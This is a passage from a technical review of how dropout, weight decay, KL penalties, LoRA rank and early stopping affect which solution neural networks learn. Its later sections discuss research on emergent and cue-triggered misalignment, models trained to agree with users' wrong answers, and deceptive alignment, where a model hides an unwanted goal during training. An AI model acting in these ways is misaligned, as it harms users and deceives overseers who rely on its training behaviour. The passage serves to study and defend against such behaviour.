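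L2 favours the same solution here, but the two penalties differ when one input is larger. If x₂ is 3, L2 favours the smallest weights that fit, which make x₂ contribute 1.8 of the output of 2. The dropout term depends on each input's contribution, wᵢxᵢ, so among the solutions that fit it favours a contribution of 1 from each input. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that dropout acts approximately like L2 on rescaled inputs in a wider family of models that includes logistic regression. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) points out that this rescaling makes the penalty independent of the inputs' scale.

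### Strong shortcuts and widespread ones

This difference matters for shortcuts that dominate because they are strong. In the linear model from the section on image and text classifiers, the shortcut is three times the size of the core feature. Suppose dropout acts on all the inputs, including each example's private one, and a share q of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut. With c = 1 − 2q and μ = 1/(1 − p), the contributions that minimise the expected loss are

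core = (1 + μ − c²) / ((1 + μ)² − c²)

shortcut = cμ / ((1 + μ)² − c²)

Under dropout, the shortcut's size cancels out and doesn't affect how much each feature contributes. With 5% exceptions and p = 0.5, the core feature contributes 0.27 and the shortcut 0.22, so the model classifies new exceptions correctly. With L2 at λ = 1, the core feature contributed 0.21 and the shortcut 0.64. Under dropout, the core feature contributes more than the shortcut at any p above zero if there are any exceptions. Without exceptions, the two contribute equally, so the model has no basis for choosing a class when they disagree.

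These results assume that each feature occupies one input. If the shortcut covers four inputs, each supplies only a quarter of the shortcut's contribution, so the dropout penalty for the same total is a quarter as large. With the other settings unchanged, the core feature then contributes 0.19 and the shortcut 0.49, and the model gets new exceptions wrong. By the same calculation, the penalty for Ortega's 196-input shortcut would be 1/49 of the penalty for the 4-input one, although SGD with L2 treats them identically. Dropout on the pixels of a photograph could therefore favour a background that fills the picture over a small object.

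In a deep network, dropout usually acts on hidden units, and the network can copy any feature onto several of them. Ten copies of a shortcut feature protect the output against dropped units as well as ten different features would.

Dropout can also make an intended rule harder to learn if the rule combines several inputs. If each input is dropped with probability p, all k inputs are present with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, this is a quarter for two inputs and an eighth for three. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) reports that dropout slows the learning of such high-order combinations. Strong weight decay slowed it only modestly, and with weight decay above 0.2 the networks learned to give the same output for every input. Slower learning of combinations helps if a network would otherwise use them to overfit. But in the XOR task that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed,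 the intended rule needs two inputs and the shortcut needs one, so input dropout would probably increase the shortcut's advantage.

### Gender as a proxy in language models

Few experiments test these predictions directly. An arXiv search for dropout together with shortcuts or spurious correlations found no test on a standard benchmark such as Waterbirds, though a single search could have missed one.

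The closest test measured gender stereotypes in BERT. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained the public BERT Large model for another 100,000 steps, raising dropout from 0.10 to 0.15 on the attention weights and 0.20 on the hidden units. They then used sentences in which other clues determine whom "she" refers to, and tested whether the model linked "she" more readily to professions in which more women work. A second test compared the model's similarity scores for "A nurse is walking" when paired with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking". A model that does not use the stereotype would have a correlation near zero on both tests.

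For comparison, they trained another BERT on text that included extra copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped.

| Measure | Public model | More dropout | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with gender, pronoun test | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with gender, similarity test | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary score, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary score, similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

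More dropout reduced reliance on gender on both tests, but it also lowered the ordinary scores. On a third task, identifying professions from biographies, more dropout made no difference. In ALBERT, a related model with no dropout by default, a dropout rate of 0.05 lowered the pronoun correlation from 0.50 to 0.21 and reduced accuracy by at most one point.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Webster and colleagues report the best of several dropout settings and compare it with the public model, so some of the change in BERT could come from the extra training or from choosing the best setting. The dropout-trained model lost more accuracy than the others when most of its layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, which suggests that the extra dropout had also removed some useful features.

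### Wrong labels in modular addition

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. The share of these wrong answers that a network reproduces is a direct measure of memorisation.

Their main network had two layers, 500 hidden neurons and an activation function that squares its input. In the main example, they trained it on half of all the questions, with 35% of the answers replaced. Without regularisation, it fitted nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still scored nearly 100% on the test questions. With weight decay of 15, training accuracy fell to about 65% because the network gave the true answers to the questions with wrong labels, while test accuracy remained near 100%.

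To find out which neurons were responsible, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were, because the general solution uses waves, as in the trigonometric circuit described earlier. Their measure is 1 if a single wave accounts for all of a neuron's weights and 1/97 if the weights are spread evenly over all the possible waves. The unregularised network had two distinct groups of neurons. Removing the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most periodic ones first lowered test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

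| Method | Memorisation in the two-layer network | Effect on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | partial at 5, almost none at 15 | nearly all became periodic |
| Dropout | fell to almost none as p rose, but very high p also prevented generalisation | nearly all became periodic |
| Batch normalisation | ranged from nearly complete to almost none, with less when there was more data | both groups remained, with the memorising one turned down |

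Batch normalisation includes a learned multiplier for each neuron, and these multipliers were larger for the periodic neurons. The memorising neurons were still there but had less influence. Some of the benefit came from training in small batches, which reduced memorisation even without normalisation.

Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay and dropout convert memorising neurons into generalising ones. The training curves partly support this, since regularised networks first fitted the wrong labels and later stopped. But Doshi and colleagues compared neurons between separately trained networks, which doesn't show that individual neurons changed roles.

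Their explanation of dropout is the same as in the linear model. The general solution needs about 49 different frequencies, so 500 neurons have room for roughly ten copies of each. Losing a few neurons therefore does little harm to the general solution, whereas memorised answers have no backup copies.

Dropout was much less effective in other networks. In transformers, rates above 0.1 didn't help. Three-layer networks with ReLU, a more common activation function, could not fit the data in most conditions, even at a dropout rate of 0.05. The researchers do not fully understand why. In networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled, more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy. Weight decay reduced memorisation in all three cases.

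If a network relies on a shortcut, though, the label of a conflicting example contradicts the network's prediction just as a wrong label would, so strong regularisation could keep it from learning from the examples that would correct it.

### Dropout and the choice between two rules

In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) tested dropout on tasks where two general rules fit the training data. In one task, the networks learned from four examples, such as aaaabaaaa with the answer b. Both "give the middle symbol" and "give the fifth symbol" fit these examples, but on aaabaaa the first rule gives b and the second gives a.

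Among one-layer transformers, 5% of runs followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly without dropout, 100% did with dropout of 0.2, and 69% did with 0.5. A more sensitive measure, based on how easily a network learns further examples of each rule, showed that the transformers preferred the middle symbol at every rate. Dropout therefore made them follow their preferred rule more consistently, though less so at 0.5 than at 0.2. Convolutional networks preferred the fifth symbol at every rate. LSTMs had no clear preference without dropout and preferred the middle symbol at 0.5.

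Dropout did change the preferred rule in another task. The only training example turned 20 copies of one symbol into 40 copies of another, which fits both "add 20" and "double". LSTMs without attention favoured adding when trained without dropout and doubling with dropout of 0.2 or more.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that a low dropout rate of 0.1 explains why LSTMs preferred the word-order rule for English questions in earlier research. Their own tasks had at most four training examples, so this is a large extrapolation. Their results do show that dropout can affect which rule a network learns, but the network's architecture had at least as much influence.

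### Longer inputs than in training

A language model trained on short texts can learn a procedure that works at any length or one that works only at the lengths it has seen. Testing the model on longer texts can distinguish the two. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026), Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found that dropout helped on this test and weight decay did not.

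The position of dropout in the network turned out to be important. Transformers usually apply dropout before their normalisation layers, which divide activations by their typical size. Dropout noise increases this typical size during training, so the layers divide by too much, and the average signal is smaller than it will be when the trained network is used. If the part that dropout is applied to supplies half of the mean squared activation, and the dropout probability p is 0.3, the signal is about 9% too small.

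Applying dropout after normalisation, just before the next weights, preserves the mean but still adds variance, by the same formula as in the linear model. Vasylenko and colleagues also designed variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), which rescales and shifts the activations so that both their mean and variance match those at inference. For activations with a mean of zero and p = 0.3, VPAD multiplies the activations that are kept by 1.20 instead of the usual 1.43.

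They took SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. They limited some of its attention layers to a sliding window of 4,000 tokens and trained it on another billion tokens without lengthening the texts. In one test, the model has to find a short piece of information hidden in a long text. RULER is a broader set of long-text tasks. The table gives scores out of 100, and all the dropout versions used p = 0.3.

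| Further training | Hidden item, 8K tokens | Hidden item, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No weight decay or dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

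All five versions scored 100 on the hidden-item test at 4K, the training length. On RULER at 4K, the versions that did best on longer texts scored 6 to 9 points lower than those without dropout. A lower dropout rate narrowed this gap but also removed much of the benefit on longer texts. With VPAD at p = 0.1, the RULER score was 80.4 at 4K, 45.2 at 8K and 2.0 at 32K.

Removing weight decay made no difference in this experiment, but it did when Vasylenko and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on texts of 2,000 tokens. In their best runs, the network with weight decay handled longer texts best at 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. The network without weight decay peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score on longer texts that was 55% higher, but its score later fell by almost half. At 44,000 steps, the network with VPAD scored 60% higher than the one without weight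 decay, and it declined much less afterwards. None of the dropout networks used weight decay, so the study doesn't show whether dropout would still help alongside it.

The benefit also appeared in Mamba2, which processes text without attention. After further training on 2,000-token texts, it scored 100 on the hidden-item test at 16K tokens with VPAD or dropout after normalisation, and 0 without dropout. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped SmolLM3 somewhat, so the effect isn't unique to dropout. The study doesn't identify the circuits involved, so dropout may have led the models to learn a different procedure or made the same procedure more robust to the unfamiliar activations that long texts produce.

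Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the opposite for adding whole numbers, where dropout of 0.2 severely impaired performance on longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to applying dropout before normalisation, but their experiments don't include addition. In SmolLM3, dropout in that position helped at 8K, so position alone may not explain the disagreement.

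## Fine-tuning language models: penalties, rank and stopping time

Most of the networks described so far were small and were trained on the same examples many times. Developers of language models instead pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, using most of the text only once. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, often for a few hundred steps. The weight decay results from modular addition don't carry over directly to either stage.

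### Weight decay in pretraining

If a model sees each text once, a stored answer rarely helps it later, so there is little memorisation for weight decay to remove. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argued that decay does not regularise in this case but changes the effective learning rate. Adam's steps are about the same size whether the weights are large or small. For example, a step of 0.0003 changes a weight of 0.04 by 0.75%, but if decay has kept the weight at 0.02, the same step changes it by 1.5%. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, this change in the effective learning rate lowers the training loss, and decay also keeps training stable in a low-precision number format.

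Later experiments also found that the effect of weight decay depends on whether the training data is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports on ordinary language models with a billion weights, trained on 96 billion tokens in total. When all the tokens were distinct, removing weight decay made training converge faster. When the model made 96 passes over one billion tokens, removing it severely worsened the loss on new text and the benchmark scores.

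With repeated data, the best λ can be far above the usual 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), it was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights that made 16 passes, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights that made 8. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that a simple formula describes the extra loss from overfitting fairly well:

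extra loss ≈ P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights, U the number of distinct tokens and P a constant fitted to the data. The extra loss doubles when the model's size doubles and halves when the amount of distinct text doubles. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. This resembles the competition between memorising and generalising in small networks. It may matter more in future because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, as Lovelace and colleagues point out.

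Engineers usually choose the weight decay λ to minimise the pretraining loss. AdamW's weights are roughly a running average of the updates from about the last 1/(αλ) steps, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps, or a third of a 100,000-step run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the best value of this fraction follows a power law in the number of training tokens per weight, so engineers can predict a good λ before a large run.

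But the λ with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best for later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion weights with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. One model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but the two versions with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and made the sentiment and topic of a text easier to detect with a probe. So even in a single pass, decay changes more than the speed of training. None of these studies used a separating test, so they don't show whether decay moves a large model from one general rule to another.

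### Weight decay in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has 262,144 weights, 1.6% as many as the matrix.

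Weight decay on adapter weights shrinks the correction they add to the model, so it pulls the model back towards its original state rather than towards a small overall weight norm. At typical settings this pull is negligible. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 5,400 examples in batches of 16, which takes about 338 steps. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay coefficient λ of 0.01, decay would shrink a weight that received no other updates by less than 0.04% over the whole run, so any influence of the settings on what such a model learns must come from something other than weight decay.

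### Narrow and general misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

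A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can fit the data in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or bad answers on any subject (the general solution). Both give the same answers to the training questions, so questions on other subjects are needed to tell them apart. The narrow solution is undesirable in itself, but it is a useful stand-in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one context and not in others.

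*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the general and narrow solutions. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty, which increases the loss as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model, suppresses the general solution. But a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again.

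In modular addition, the general rule was both more efficient and the one the designer wanted. Here the cheaper solution is the worse one.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose one input has size 3 and is active on every question, while another has size 1 and is active only on medical questions. Training has to raise the tendency to give bad advice on medical questions from 0 to 1. The larger input supplies 0.9 of that change, as did the shortcut that was three times the size of the core feature. Because this input is also active on questions about cookery, the tendency there rises to 0.9 too.

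If the developer adds a strong enough penalty on changes to answers about other subjects, the always-active input contributes almost nothing and the medical input supplies nearly all of the change. If the developer then removes the penalty, further training can raise the total change from 1 to 2, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as answers become more confident. The always-active input supplies 0.9 of this increase, and the model gives bad advice about cookery again. These numbers are only illustrative, but the return to the general solution does not require weight decay, which is weak in fine-tuning.

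### Defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways for a company that offers fine-tuning to its customers to prevent emergent misalignment. Their KL penalty was λ_KL times the divergence between the new and original models' output probabilities, with λ_KL = 0.1. They also tried the following:

- a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations
- adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to supply it
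- inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to behave badly, so that bad answers require less change in its normal behaviour
- mixing in 5% of ordinary helpful conversations, chosen either at random or because misaligned models found them much less likely than the original model did

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The first two columns give the share of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless but unfamiliar task, algebra in which the operators have swapped meanings.

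| Defence | General questions | Medical questions | Swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 20.2% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Evil direction added | 0.2% | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 34.6% |
| Random conversations | 4.4% | 52.0% | 28.5% |
| Selected conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

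A defence that produced the narrow solution would score low in the first column and near 52% in the second. Selected conversations came closest to this, while the KL penalty kept only part of the medical behaviour. Each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues chose the strength of each defence after seeing how it traded off these measures, so the table shows the defences at favourable settings.

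Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, where the narrow and general solutions agree. The penalty therefore can't distinguish between two models that give the same probabilities on those data. It can still help by limiting how far the model changes. Across four harmful datasets, it cut misaligned answers by 90% to 92% on general questions and by 31% to 62% within the training subject.

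The same limit explains the failure on swapped algebra. Suppose the original model gives the desired token a probability q, and training minimises the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the KL divergence. The new probability that minimises this loss is 99.6% if q is 1%, but only 68% if q is one in a million. The penalty therefore most restricts learning of answers to which the original model gave almost no probability, whether they are harmful or not.

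The KL penalty did less harm to performance on more realistic tasks. It slightly raised accuracy on reading questions in Faroese, from 41.6% to 44.6%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where the model learns from scores for its own attempts, accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1, and 61.3% at 1.0, below the 66.3% the model scored before training. The evil direction was harmless in the table's algebra task, but at the same strength it reduced accuracy on school mathematics to 38.3%.

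### Choosing where the penalty applies

A KL penalty can separate the two solutions directly if developers compute it on inputs where the solutions differ. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in a spring 2025 project for SPAR, a research programme. They compared seven methods for selective generalisation, their term for learning something useful from the data without also learning an unwanted disposition. Each method could use a small set of examples of good behaviour that did not cover every test situation.

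In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, and about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers were used to try to stop the misalignment from spreading beyond medicine. Adding these examples to the training mix was not enough. The model learned the examples but did not behave well more generally, and giving them more weight made it learn less from the medical data. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off between learning the medical data and behaving well elsewhere, and training longer with the penalty improved this trade-off further. The penalty also outperformed more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each training step that would affect the good examples.

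Kaczér and colleagues found that selected conversations worked better than a KL penalty. The two results don't conflict, because one penalty was applied to the harmful training data and the other to examples of good behaviour. A penalty on good examples also gives the model more information per example than ordinary training on them, since it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the original model's, while cross-entropy uses only the token that appears in the text.

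A second experiment is closer to the shortcut problems in earlier sections. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model could fit these examples either by checking the answer or by agreeing with the user. Training made the model better at mathematics, including related problems not in the data, but also more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. The same happened on questions about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine.

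Here the extra examples protected the model from agreeing with wrong divisors only if they were also about divisors, and corrections of wrong answers about capital cities did not help. In a simpler task, Azarbal and colleagues taught the same kind of model to assign colours to points depending on a trigger word. They then swapped two of the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. Adding extra data for one trigger word from another category preserved the original rule for that word but did little for the rest. Using five trigger words from one category also brought some improvement in categories that the extra data did not cover.

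A penalty on other inputs can determine which solution the model learns, but only in the kinds of situations those inputs represent. To choose the right examples for the penalty, the developer still has to work out which inputs would distinguish the solutions.

Other constraints may also stop working as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes penalising a small set of internal features associated with misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training, even though the penalty was still in place.

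### LoRA rank

A low rank might push a model towards the general solution. Learning to write insecure code only when asked for code requires new, specific features, and a low-rank update may not have room for them. Amplifying a general tendency the model already has may be easier. A team at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). They predicted that misalignment would be highest at intermediate ranks, because models trained at the lowest ranks would learn too little and those trained at the highest would have room for the narrow solution.

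They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misalignment rose until around rank 50 and then declined, as predicted.

This evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two of the questions, "quick buck" and one about a wish, produced most of the effect. Other questions showed different patterns. To fit the model in memory, the researchers stored its weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed in precision as well as rank. An answer also had to be coherent to count as misaligned. Models that fitted the data better answered in code more often, and the judge tended to rate such answers as incoherent, which could explain some of the decline.

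Work cited by Kaczér and colleagues also provides evidence against the first half of the prediction. In that work, a rank of 1 in only a few layers was enough to cause emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. The datasets were different, so the rank at which misalignment peaks probably depends on what the model is learning.

### Stopping early

More training took the network from memorising to the intended rule in modular addition, but it can do the opposite in fine-tuning on harmful data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure code and saved copies during training. They compared each copy with a control fine-tuned on secure code, using 720 completions of neutral sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They needed the control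 because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and these two had more than 200 billion weights each. Three others became misaligned with one seed. The runs lasted about 40 steps, and the table shows the last copy saved before the difference from the control became statistically significant.

| Model and run | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned |
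|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early kept at least 90% of the task performance. But the right stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36 and differed between two seeds of the same model, so developers would have to test for misalignment during each run. "Safe" means only that no significant difference was found in 720 completions.

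Outside developers can't get checkpoints from the middle of GPT-4o's training, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its misalignment relative to the control fell by 76.5%. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate.

Stopping early did not prevent misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task, and none learned 90% of it before that. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too similar to the harm and safety questions in the test. The models' general truthfulness declined later, and in only seven of the 12. In four of the six cases analysed, stopping early prevented this decline while retaining at least 90% of the task performance.

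A model may learn insecure code as a narrow habit first and a general one later, while for medical advice the narrow and general habits develop together. Some evidence suggests that stopping training early can hide misalignment. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version.

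### Misalignment that needs a cue

A third solution lies between the narrow and general ones. The model behaves well on most questions but misbehaves broadly when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, even on subjects those data never covered. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern after several treatments that appeared to have worked.

Researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight general questions. They repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data.

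| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

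Later training on good examples also left some misalignment in place. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, and 0.41% of its answers in the coding format were misaligned. That is a large improvement, but the original model gave no misaligned answers.

Inoculation prompting made the training instruction a cue for the trained behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that told it to do so. When that prompt was used again after training, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In other experiments, prompts with similar wording but the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back.

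These results are consistent with a model lowering its training loss partly by changing its general behaviour and partly by responding to features of the training prompts. Training on ordinary conversations works against the general change, because the model has to behave well in them, but it doesn't constrain behaviour on prompts in the coding format. Adding more pictures of stars in their usual corners has the same limitation. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, but a penalty computed only on ordinary conversations should also leave behaviour on coding-format prompts unconstrained.

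#### Clean averages

This makes an average score a poor guide to which solution a model has learned. Suppose 1% of real prompts contain the cue, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22% of those and no others. The overall rate is 0.22%. A test without the cue will give a rate of zero, whatever its size. A random sample of 1,000 real prompts has an 11% chance of producing no misaligned answers at all. If it produces two or three, they will look like rare accidents unless someone notices what the prompts had in common.

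Averages can also hide differences between questions. In the mixtures of code and conversation, the average rate in the coding format rose with the share of insecure code. But for the question about a wish, the rate was sometimes higher with less insecure code, and repeated runs with six seeds confirmed this. That question was also one of the two that accounted for most of the peak in the LoRA experiment, so a different set of questions might have moved the peak to another rank or removed it.

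### Doubts about emergent misalignment

Several researchers question how robust or how surprising emergent misalignment is. The original rate of 20% misaligned answers for GPT-4o came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked as interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced misalignment. As few as 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and more risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used one model and mostly one dataset. Their experiment weakens claims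 that misalignment is shallow and easily reversed more than it weakens the original effect, which they reproduced. The other studies here could have the same problem, since any treatment that adds data may change the length or style of answers along with their content.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) accept that emergent misalignment is real but argue that it is an ordinary and predictable kind of generalisation. They compared the original model's internal activations on 822 user prompts with its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The further a prompt was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with a mean correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because they averaged the scores of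 prompts at similar distances and used the layer with the strongest correlation.

Rewriting medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction in the activations that corresponded to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the direction in a model trained on medical advice. Trying to remove the medical-advice model's misalignment with the insecure-code direction made it worse.

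If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, "narrow" and "general" are the ends of a range, and a fine-tuned model's behaviour fades with distance from its training data. That would explain why a coding format makes misalignment reappear, why training on medical advice affects answers to questions about harm sooner than training on code does, and why training examples about capital cities don't prevent agreement on divisors. Models can still learn different solutions, in which the behaviour fades at different rates, and penalties or extra data can change that rate.

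### Do the settings matter beyond the fit?

A simpler view is that fine-tuning settings affect misalignment only through how well the model fits the harmful data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. They then tried to break this link with 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model (Qwen2.5-32B) and one dataset of risky financial advice. Some of the schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate to move the model out of one solution and into another.

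Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. With few test questions, some pairs seemed to qualify, but the largest difference shrank as the number of questions grew, as it would if it were mostly noise. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same or a lower loss. They used only LoRA, and they acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to essentially the same solution.

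Early stopping is compatible with this view, because a model can master the coding task while its loss is still falling as it becomes more confident. The copy from step 8 may have 93% of the skill and still fit the data less closely than the final model. The same applies to GPT-4o at the lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein show that developers can keep most of the skill without most of the misalignment. But they didn't match the models on loss or confidence, so their results don't show that two models with the same fit behave differently.

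The rank experiment is harder to reconcile with this view. As the rank rose above about 50, the loss on held-out insecure code kept falling but misalignment also declined, the opposite of what the view predicts. Because the rates were low and the precision changed, this result casts doubt on the view but doesn't refute it.

Penalties can affect which solution fine-tuning finds. Soligo and colleagues argue that a narrow solution fits the medical data, but ordinary training misses it because the general solution needs a smaller change. Azarbal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same 300 good examples alongside the same harmful data. Using them for a KL penalty instead of ordinary training improved behaviour for a given level of the medical habit.

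The successful penalties and data mixtures gave the model information about other subjects, while the schedules only changed how its weights were updated. The effects of learning rate and rank remain open. A fair test would compare several values of each at the same loss, on questions with and without cues from the training data. The existing evidence comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning of models well behind the current best. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment suggests that results from models with a few billion weights could underestimate the problem in larger ones.

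## Using these settings to favour the intended solution

In modular addition, weight decay favours the intended rule because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. A designer could try to create this effect deliberately by finding a penalty that is lower for the intended solution than for any proxy and adding it to the loss. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reason in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that if two solutions fit the data equally well, training should end with the one that has the lower penalty. This would be most valuable where nobody can supply examples on which the solutions differ, since adding data can't help there.

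The plan fails if some proxy incurs a smaller penalty than the intended solution, and a designer usually can't measure either penalty in advance. Most of the debate is therefore about which solution each type of penalty favours.

### Which goal is simplest to store

In deceptive alignment, a model has a goal its developers wouldn't want but behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. AI safety researchers have reached opposite conclusions in informal online discussions about what weight decay would do to such a model.

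One side expects weight decay to gradually remove the hidden goal. Many different hidden goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so the training loss would not stop one from changing into another. If a model's hidden goal is to make paperclips, but "make staples" could be stored with smaller weights, decay should slowly move the goal towards staples. Dropping the hidden goal and aiming only to do well in training might need even smaller weights.

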